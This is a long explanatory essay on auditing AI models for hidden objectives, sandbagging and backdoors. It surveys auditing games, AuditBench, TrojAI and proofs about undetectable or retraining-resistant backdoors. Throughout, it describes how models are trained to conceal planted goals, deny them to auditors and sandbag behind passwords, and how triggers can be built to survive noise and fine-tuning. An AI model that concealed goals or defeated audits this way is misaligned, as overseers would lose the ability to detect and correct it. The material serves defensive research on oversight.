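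*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that ARC's approach can estimate a network's average output substantially more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The result applies to simple, wide networks with random, untrained weights. Training adds the structure that an auditor wants to understand, and ARC doesn't yet have a general way to include it in the estimates.

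In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every surprising result of a calculation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing it through training, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

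Even ARC doesn't expect a worst-case guarantee from finished weights alone. ARC acknowledges in its post that standard analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody had obfuscated the weights cryptographically. It therefore plans to watch the training process and record new structure as it appears, but says its researchers don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to do this.

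### Nanda's case for imperfect methods

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Without such a method, developers have to find jailbreaks one at a time.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once had similar hopes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he now doubts that either interpretability or black-box testing will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. He suggests defining "highly reliable" roughly as a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

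He objects that supporters of interpretability hold black-box testing to a stricter standard than their own methods. Interpretability tools also miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check their explanations against. Models contain many messy special cases, so even an auditor who understood 99 per cent of a model could not be sure that the rest contained no deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that researchers still don't know how confident to be in any one of them.

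One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. Another replied that existing explanations covered about 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of a model that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda accepted that the idea might work with a stricter definition of understanding, but doubted that it was practical.

Nanda still wants auditors to use interpretability, as one of several imperfect checks. Suppose three checks each miss 20 per cent of deceptive models. Only 0.8 per cent will get past all three if the checks fail independently, but 20 per cent will if the same disguise works against every check. A white-box check can therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate than a black-box test, as long as it fails on different models.

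Nanda's team has accordingly moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that researchers can test on current ones (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). ARC acknowledges that its more theoretical approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

A good average result offers little protection against a malicious trainer, who can study an auditor's method and look for a model that defeats it. Average reliability is much more useful for accidental traits, because nobody has chosen the model for its ability to pass the audit. A model that conceals a trait falls somewhere between these cases. Nanda thinks a smart enough AI might learn to make its calculations opaque to particular tools, although this may be harder than faking its answers.

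Measuring average reliability requires models whose hidden traits are already known. Researchers usually have to plant these traits, as in AuditBench, a collection of models made for testing auditors. *Sleeper Agents* deliberately trained backdoors into language models. In a discussion of the study, one author argued that the models were a good analogy for deceptive alignment because their reasoning was consistent with it. Another participant thought it was easy to argue that malicious actors could create such backdoors, but harder to argue that they would arise naturally. If planted traits are easier to find than accidental ones, success rates measured on planted traits will make auditors overconfident about the models developers release.

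## What auditing experiments found with and without access to weights

When researchers plant behaviours in a model, they can measure how often auditors find them. To measure what access to the weights contributes, they would also have to give equally skilled auditors different levels of access to the same model. Experiments so far have only partly done this, because auditors who get more access usually also get different tools, data or time.

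### Training data in Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with four teams and one model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. Developers often train chatbots using a *reward model*, a second model that imitates human judges and scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents about these mistakes and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this objective.

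All the teams received the model, and all but one could also use a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the team without the data failed.

Some of the teams' methods involved only talking to the model. When auditors asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. They also tried *prefilling*, or writing the first words of the model's answer for it. When those words resembled the start of a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued by naming reward models.

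The most successful team used the model's internals and needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which sparse autoencoder features activated. One of them was most active on training documents about reward models' mistakes. Any team that found these documents could read the list of mistakes in them or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject.

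Anthropic later found an easier way to get the same result without using the model. Its researchers searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the team's sentence, and this found the documents just as effectively. The team's success is therefore weaker evidence for white-box access than it first appears.

The internals were more useful for explaining a particular answer. If an auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for text like the recipe only finds more recipes. But some of the patterns active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched these patterns on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

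Anthropic's summary doesn't specify whether the team that failed had the weights. That team's failure suggests that access to the training data mattered, but one team isn't enough to show how far auditors would get with weights alone. The researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. They also note that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it. Outside auditors seldom receive training data anyway, so they are in a similar position to the team that failed.

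### One investigator with thirteen sets of tools

Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to compare auditing tools on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours chosen for the study included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes the tests for impossible programming problems without solving them.

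The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to reveal it. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents about an AI that had it. The milder training against revealing the behaviour used example answers that kept it hidden, and the tougher training also penalised answers that revealed it.

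The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and use whichever extra tool the researchers had added. It then submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
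|---|---|
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. Another tool makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the automated versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the responses at once.

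The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations. Among models given the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those that had learned from documents, but the rate stayed at about 34 per cent for those that had learned from conversations. Among models given the tougher training, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

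The three best tools are described as "black-box", but they require more control than an ordinary user has. An auditor must be able to change the exact text that the model receives, including the markers that separate speakers. A developer can refuse to allow this through its interface, but anyone who holds the weights can do it. Access to the weights would therefore guarantee that an auditor could use these tools too.

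The white-box tools were also limited. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle gave the agent a fixed report based on 50 standard prompts, so the agent couldn't look at the activations for its own prompts. The autoencoder came from the original Llama model, so it might have had no feature for something that the extra training added. The results are therefore better evidence about these particular tools than about the value of having weights.

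### When good evidence doesn't lead to a finding

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent find more behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without automation, the agent never used the tool. The automated version raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points, more than three times the best average gain from white-box tools. It gave the agent the same kind of access to the target, so the gain came entirely from making better use of that access.

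Other tools distracted the agent. When it had summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the target about a third as often as without them. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue suspicions from the summaries, such as that the target wanted to preserve itself. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the agent investigated those instead.

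Even relevant evidence could be hard to interpret. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked whether the model was writing code just to pass the tests.

White-box tools could still make a large difference on individual models. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But it did slightly better with automated prefilling and text completion, succeeding in 15 runs with each.

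No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, in which the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write messages from users, the model invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

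Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available in 2026, so these success rates probably understate what AI investigators could do that year. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that automation may matter less as agents improve. A better investigator could also get more out of the white-box tools, but it might improve just as much at chatting with the target model.

### False alarms about clean models

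All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't provide a false positive rate. The agent also wasn't penalised for wrong guesses. If it had submitted the same ten guesses for every model, and five of those guesses matched behaviours in the collection, it would have succeeded on 5 of every 14 models, or about 36 per cent, without examining any of them. The real agent, which did investigate the models, had roughly the same success rate with chat alone. An auditor who named ten possible faults in every model, at least nine of them wrong, would not be much use to a developer.

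The UK's AI Security Institute ran an auditing game about *sandbagging*, which is when a model hides its true abilities during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team added odd habits to two of them to mislead the auditors.

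The auditors had the weights throughout. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes to look for deception. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | With retraining |
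|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking exercise | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence, because under the rules they needed to be at least 90 per cent confident to be credited with catching a sandbagger.

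Reading Cedar's answers didn't help the auditors. Its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like those of a model that couldn't do any better. The probes of Cedar's activations correctly showed signs of deception on many of the tests, but the auditors didn't trust this evidence.

They had some reason for this. The same probes reacted to double negatives, which Baobab and Oak both used, and a badly chosen baseline made Maple look deceptive. After the game, the researchers examined the original Llama model that Cedar and Oak came from. On the tests, its most active sparse autoencoder pattern was about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused any. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

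Retraining gave clearer evidence. Training Cedar on one correct answer greatly improved its results, which convinced the auditors that it had been hiding its abilities. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercise. The researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's success rate by 35 percentage points. But training the clean Baobab on one correct answer also raised its score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

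The skill of the people hiding the behaviour also mattered. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, auditors who could only read answers and try prompts caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and made no false accusations. They had less access and time than in the final game, but did better because the sandbaggers were less convincing and the clean models had no misleading habits.

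The final game's rules both helped and hindered the auditors. The opposing team wasn't allowed to train its models to defeat white-box detectors, as a malicious developer might. But the auditors weren't allowed to try to trace each model to the original it came from. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with some extra layers that did nothing, and the auditors had a trusted copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing the two models' weights would probably have cleared Yew quickly, and a real auditor would be free to do that.

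### What a clean twin adds

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors two similar models and asked which one had a hidden behaviour. An auditor guessing at random would be right half the time.

In the first round, one image classifier in each pair labelled a picture as a truck if it contained a small red triangle in one corner. This worked about 90 per cent of the time, while the twins' accuracy on ordinary pictures differed by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. The auditors tried several methods:

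| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the pictures | 58% |
| Comparing the models' internal patterns | 9 of 15 |
| Comparing which pixels influenced the answers | 11 of 15 |
| Searching for activation changes with a large effect | 43% |
| Changing pictures along the gradient | 82% |
| The same, with a hint | 100% |

Nine correct choices out of 15 is weak evidence, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 30 per cent of the time. The successful method used gradients to change each picture slightly in the direction that would most increase the model's error, then compared the effect on the two models. With a hint, the auditors identified the compromised classifier in every pair by looking only at trucks, but they never reconstructed its trigger, a red triangle.

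The method also identified the correct model every time in a second round, but this test was easier. The other team had trained only one of the two models to resist this type of attack, and the auditors were measuring that difference.

Having a twin to compare against helped less with language models. In one pair, the compromised model claimed that incurable diseases could be cured. Comparing the twins' internals produced only weak evidence of this, but after a hint to ask for stories about someone with cancer, the auditors found that the compromised model wrote more happy endings. In another pair, one model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. After a strong hint, the auditors discovered this by comparing how well the two models predicted a large collection of text, which requires the probabilities a model assigns to words but not its weights.

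The auditors did find some clues that only white-box access could provide. They looked at the architecture of the model that gave false medical information and saw that it still had extra layers from its fine-tuning. For a model that promoted the detergent brand Tide, they used attention patterns, which show how strongly the model connects different words, to find prompts with emojis that triggered the promotion. They examined this model's internals in several other ways but found nothing useful.

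A real audit is harder than choosing between twins, because the auditor doesn't know that anyone has planted anything.

### Backdoor detection in the TrojAI competition

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a much larger test that included clean models. Its TrojAI programme asked research teams to write software to detect backdoors in previously unseen models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

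The main measure was the *AUC*, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The most successful approach, *trigger inversion*, works backwards from a model to find an input that would activate a backdoor. The table gives its best reported result in five of the rounds.

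| Round | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network security, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many backdoors or raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.92. If the auditor sets a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models, the detector will catch only about 37 per cent of the backdoored ones. Accepting false alarms on 10 per cent of clean models would raise this to about 76 per cent.

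The perfect score on language models depended on the type of backdoor. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that had to produce a fixed response more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators later tested the best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and at worst their performance fell to roughly random guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, less reliable triggers usually lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

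An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly. If a trigger works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

TrojAI also showed the value of a clean model for comparison. The evaluators made all the backdoored language models by fine-tuning public ones, so the teams could look for unusual changes from the original. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection significantly easier. Detectors that relied on weight statistics worked less well on models the evaluators had trained from scratch, because there was no single original to compare them with.

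False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors sometimes flagged such shortcuts as planted triggers.

People may not recognise a trigger even after it has been found. In a related competition in 2024, researchers reconstructed triggers from an image classifier and asked 100 people to identify them from a list of eight options. With one method, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish, but only 5 per cent recognised the texture of elephant skin.

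The detectors also tended to adapt too closely to the models in each round. Many worked on a new architecture but were very sensitive to details such as training length. The programme didn't cover the largest language models. Reese and colleagues regard these as an unsolved security problem because they accept so many inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas instead of fixed phrases.

The competition showed that software with access to the complete model can detect many simple backdoors, including some that would be almost impossible to find by trying random inputs. But it didn't measure how much worse the same teams would have done without the weights.

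### From planted behaviours to real ones

If a method can't find a planted behaviour, an auditor has little reason to trust it on a real one. Success with planted behaviours is harder to interpret, because brief training on one habit can change a small, recognisable part of a model, while a trait that developed throughout training might be more spread out. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models unrealistically easy to audit.

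The sandbagging models may have been harder to catch than real ones in one respect. Their makers had trained them to underperform automatically, without having to reason about when to do it. A model that chose to sandbag might write down its plan, where an auditor could read it. But Taylor and colleagues also warn that such a model might notice and resist attempts to reveal its abilities, so real sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect.

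In AuditBench, the agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The rate was 22.2 per cent on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the tougher training. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a real model with a hidden trait.

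The AuditBench researchers also checked 11,060 of the agent's investigations for problems they hadn't planted, and found that in about a fifth of them the target model finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. Nearly all of these models had gone through the tougher training against confession. The researchers traced the problem to their own training data, where 11.2 per cent of the examples contained a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers flagged for this fault fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

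They noticed this fault in the models' outputs and explained it from the training data, without needing the weights for either step. But the fault was very common, which made it much easier to notice than a rare one would be.

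## Whether a backdoor must be found before it can be removed

The undetectability proofs show that an auditor may be unable to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. They don't show that the backdoor will survive changes to the model or to how it is used, and the owner can make such changes without knowing whether there is a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

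Their broad definition of a backdoor covers any model that is accurate on average but makes errors where its maker chose. For example, a tax office might buy a model that picks out suspicious tax returns, without knowing that it always passes returns from people on a secret list. Nobody on the list has to alter their return, so there is no trigger to find.

A remedy also has to cost less than training a new model. Otherwise the bank could simply throw Snoogle's classifier away and start again.

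### Correcting a faulty adding program

The 2024 paper starts with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n, which means it keeps only the remainder after dividing the result by n. The program gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which ones.

Suppose n is 100, so the program keeps the last two digits. It should answer 85 for 47 + 38, but it answers 0. Instead of asking for 47 + 38 directly, the user picks a random number, such as 71, and asks the program three other questions:

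1. 47 + 71 = 118, which becomes 18.
2. 38 − 71 = −33, which becomes 67.
3. 18 + 67 = 85.

The 71 cancels out, so the result is correct even though the program would have got the original question wrong. If n is large, all three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). The user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result. A majority of 101 runs would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

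This simple version wouldn't stop an attacker who knew about it. The third question always has the same answer as the original, so the attacker could corrupt every addition whose answer is 85. Those additions are only 100 of the program's 20,000 possible inputs, but the correction would fail every time. To resist an attacker, each question has to be random when taken on its own, and the user has to combine the answers without the program's help.

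### Which tasks the theorems cover

The 2024 proofs meet these conditions for a few types of task. The simplest is calculating a score that is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the correct loan score is 2 × income − 3 × debt, with income and debt measured in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of $20,000 and debts of $30,000 should score −5, but Snoogle's model gives 20.

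The bank ignores that answer and asks about two other points on a straight line with the applicant:

| Income | Debt | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −5, by continuing the line |

The bank repeats this with other random lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't change the result. The bank doesn't need any correctly labelled applications, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

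Continuing a line magnifies small errors, which limits this method. Under the theorem, the final error can be up to 20n times the model's usual error, where n is the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, the model's score would have to be within 1/20,000 of the correct score on most applications to keep the final error below 1. An attacker can also choose where the result falls within this margin, which could decide the outcome for an applicant close to the threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second method that prevents a consistent bias in either direction, but it needs some trusted examples and assumes that any noise in the correct scores is harmless.

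The same approach works for polynomials, which can include terms such as income × debt, but the errors can grow much faster. For a polynomial of degree d with n inputs, the growth is on the order of (nd²)^d. Ignoring constants, this is about 16 million for 1,000 inputs and a degree of 2.

If an application consists of yes-or-no answers, the bank may be able to build a complete replacement classifier. Any rule for such applications can be written as a weighted sum of *parities*, which check whether a chosen group of answers contains an even or odd number of noes. This works when no parity in the correct rule has a very small weight, as in decision trees with only a few questions.

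The bank first queries Snoogle's classifier to list the parities that matter. Every sufficiently accurate classifier leads to the same list, so Snoogle can't influence it. The bank then calculates the weights from its own labelled applications, so the list is the only part of the new classifier that comes from Snoogle's.

"Sufficiently accurate" is a strict requirement, though. For trees that ask at most three questions, the theorem applies only if Snoogle's classifier is wrong on at most one application in 2,304. For six questions, the limit is about one in 147,000. The bank can test whether the classifier is this accurate, but it would need so many labelled applications that it might be able to train its own classifier.

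All these theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly across the possible range. Real loan applications aren't, and neither are photographs, since an image made of random pixels looks like static. The theorems therefore don't cover ordinary image classifiers or language models.

If the correct answers follow no pattern, the bank can't infer one from another, so it can't use the model's good answers to correct its bad ones. The bank therefore has to assume some pattern, which requires knowing something about lending, but it doesn't have to trust anything about Snoogle's model that it can't test.

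None of the methods in the 2024 paper requires the weights, so the strongest reply to the undetectability proofs gives white-box auditors no direct advantage. But the proofs assume the model is a fixed function. If Snoogle ran the classifier on its own servers, it could change the answers when it noticed the bank's unusual queries. A bank that held the weights could rule this out by running the classifier itself.

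### Averaging over noisy copies

In their 2022 backdoor paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy that also needs only queries. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each and averages the model's outputs. If a small change to the application triggers the backdoor, the noise may destroy the trigger in most of the copies.

For a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, they prove that:

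change in averaged output ≤ 3.84 × size of the change to the input ÷ noise level

This holds for any model, no matter how maliciously it was designed. The bank can estimate the average to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, from about 740 copies, whatever the number of inputs. That takes little computation for a small classifier but a lot for a large model that answers millions of queries.

More noise protects against larger triggers but makes ordinary answers worse. The theorem limits the added error to:

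2 × L × noise level × √(number of inputs)

L measures how quickly the correct output changes as the input changes. The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, L is 0.001 and the noise level is 1. Then the added error is at most 0.2, and the theorem guarantees that a change of length 0.065 moves the averaged output by at most 0.25.

In a network of this size, the key to the random-feature backdoor has a length of 20, which is about 300 times as long. For the same guarantee, the bank would have to raise the noise level to about 307. The limit on the added error would then be 61, which is useless because the outputs lie between −1 and 1. These are worst-case limits, and the 2022 paper cites experiments in which several networks stayed accurate with added noise. But the bank can't choose a suitable noise level without knowing the size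 of Snoogle's trigger, and Snoogle can choose a larger trigger if it knows the noise level.

Snoogle can also make a trigger resistant to noise by using an *error-correcting code*, which stores information with enough repetition to survive some damage. If the trigger is a secret string of 256 binary digits and the noise flips each digit 10 per cent of the time, the string would almost never survive intact. Storing each digit nine times and having the network use the majority value would raise the chance of survival to about 80 per cent. The signature backdoor would need a further change, because noise also alters the part of the application that the signature covers.

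Goldwasser and colleagues raise a more general objection in the 2024 paper. Averaging assumes that the model answers correctly for most inputs near the one in question, but an attacker can corrupt the answers for all of those nearby inputs. Few ordinary applications would be among them, so the model's measured accuracy would barely change. Their own method avoids this problem by querying the model on inputs from across the whole range.

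### Retraining

A bank with the weights could instead train the classifier a little further on trusted examples to try to disrupt a backdoor. This may fail because ordinary examples never activate the backdoor, just as they never activated the component that responded to loan amounts ending in 4471. The signature backdoor usually survives for this reason.

The 2022 paper also proves, more generally, that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it, whatever examples or measure of error the bank uses. The new network is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

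The method runs three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final layer outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.5. Suppose all three copies output 1. Changing a single weight in one copy can't affect the other two, so at worst the total falls from 3 to 2 and the final output stays the same. Small changes to the final layer's own weights don't change the output either. Gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each weight separately, so every gradient is zero and the network stays as it was.

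This is less of an obstacle for a bank that examines the weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the three copies are hidden, and the bank could keep one of them and replace its abrupt yes-or-no steps with smooth functions before retraining. Snoogle could disguise the copies by rearranging their parts, but a classifier whose gradients were zero on every example would still be suspicious. The bank could also add random noise to all the weights, which would affect all three copies at once.

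The theorem therefore shows that retraining can't remove every backdoor, but it doesn't show that retraining usually fails. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether anyone could make the random-feature backdoors survive retraining while keeping them undetectable.

Experiments on image classifiers in 2026 gave mixed results. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor more in some combinations of network and dataset than in others, and concluded that fine-tuning alone was unreliable. Eggen and colleagues got similar results from pruning networks or adding noise to the weights. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors in language models could persist through safety training.

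Uneven results are a bigger problem for a bank than for researchers, who have the trigger and can measure how often it still works after retraining. A bank without the trigger can't tell whether retraining removed the backdoor from its classifier. Retraining for longer may reduce the classifier's accuracy, and the bank still won't know whether the backdoor is gone.

### Checking how the model was made

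The bank could avoid this uncertainty through *verified training*, which means confirming that a model came from the agreed data, code and random numbers. This prevents a backdoor from getting in, so nobody has to remove it later.

The random-feature backdoor tampers only with the random numbers, so one precaution is to have several servers generate them together. Suppose three servers each choose 0 or 1, and the training run uses the remainder after dividing their total by two. If they choose 1, 0 and 1, the result is 0. One honest server is enough to make the result random, as long as the others can't see its choice before making their own. Each server therefore publishes a cryptographically sealed version of its choice first, and the servers open the seals only after all of them have chosen.

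Software developers use a similar check called a *reproducible build*. Several people independently compile the same source code and compare the binaries. If every bit matches, the binary came from that source code, and nobody has to search the machine code for an addition that isn't in the source. But the source code could still contain a backdoor, so somebody has to read it.

Three differences make this harder for models:

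- **Cost.** Rebuilding most programs takes minutes or hours, while repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original.
- **Rounding.** Small rounding differences can grow during training, so two honest runs may produce different weights unless the developer fixes the order of every calculation.
- **Readability.** People can read source code, but a large model's training data may be far too big for anyone to read. A verified run on poisoned data would faithfully produce a poisoned model.

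An auditor could reduce the computation needed by asking the developer to save checkpoints and then repeating only some of the stages between them. Suppose there are 1,000 stages and the auditor repeats 20 chosen at random. The auditor would have about an 88 per cent chance of repeating at least one tampered stage if the developer tampered with 100, but only a 2 per cent chance if the developer tampered with one. Repeating stages also wouldn't reveal the random-feature backdoor, because the auditor would start from the same tampered numbers and get the same result.

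Verified training also requires an agreed training method, which a developer that sells its expertise may not want to reveal to a customer. An auditor working inside the company would be better placed to verify training, especially if the audit began before training.

The owner of an infected computer can also remove malware without finding it, by erasing the disk, installing a clean copy of the operating system and restoring personal files from a backup. This usually works, although some malware survives in firmware or returns with the restored files.

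The owner can do this because the operating system is available from a trusted source and is separate from the personal files. A model has no such separation, since the same weights may contain both the ability the bank paid for and a backdoor. There may also be no clean copy. The closest equivalents are returning to a checkpoint from before the suspected tampering or retraining from scratch. Both require training records or data, and the bank could choose a safe checkpoint only if it knew when the tampering happened.

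### Removing a trigger or a goal

The remedies need different kinds of access:

| Remedy | Access needed | What it can do about a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about random inputs | Queries, and sometimes trusted examples | Neutralise it, but only for tasks with a known structure |
| Averaging over noisy copies | Queries | Neutralise it if the trigger is small compared with the noise |
| Retraining | Weights, or an interface that allows fine-tuning | Sometimes weaken or remove it |
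| Verified training | Data, code, random numbers and training records | Prevent tampering during training |

These methods work less well against a goal that a model acquired in training. The random-input method comes closest to working, because its proofs don't depend on who chose the bad answers or why. If a model calculated loan scores correctly except when it saw a rare sign that testing was over, the method would correct those scores too. But it relies on the model giving good answers almost everywhere else, so it wouldn't help if the goal influenced many ordinary answers. It also needs a way to calculate one answer from several unrelated ones, which nobody knows how to do for a request such as writing a program or negotiating a contract.

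Averaging over noisy copies would do little against a model that responds to the meaning of a message. An auditor could reword "the evaluation has finished" in many ways, and a capable model would still detect the same meaning in each version.

Retraining could remove a goal that affected the model's answers during retraining. But if the model behaved well throughout, retraining could reinforce the goal instead, as Christiano fears. The auditor would have the same problem as the bank, because good behaviour afterwards could mean either that the goal was gone or that the model was still hiding it.

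Verified training can show that nobody tampered with the process, but it doesn't rule out unwanted goals that arise by accident. The training records could help an auditor test earlier checkpoints and find out when a suspicious behaviour first appeared, but only after somebody had noticed it.
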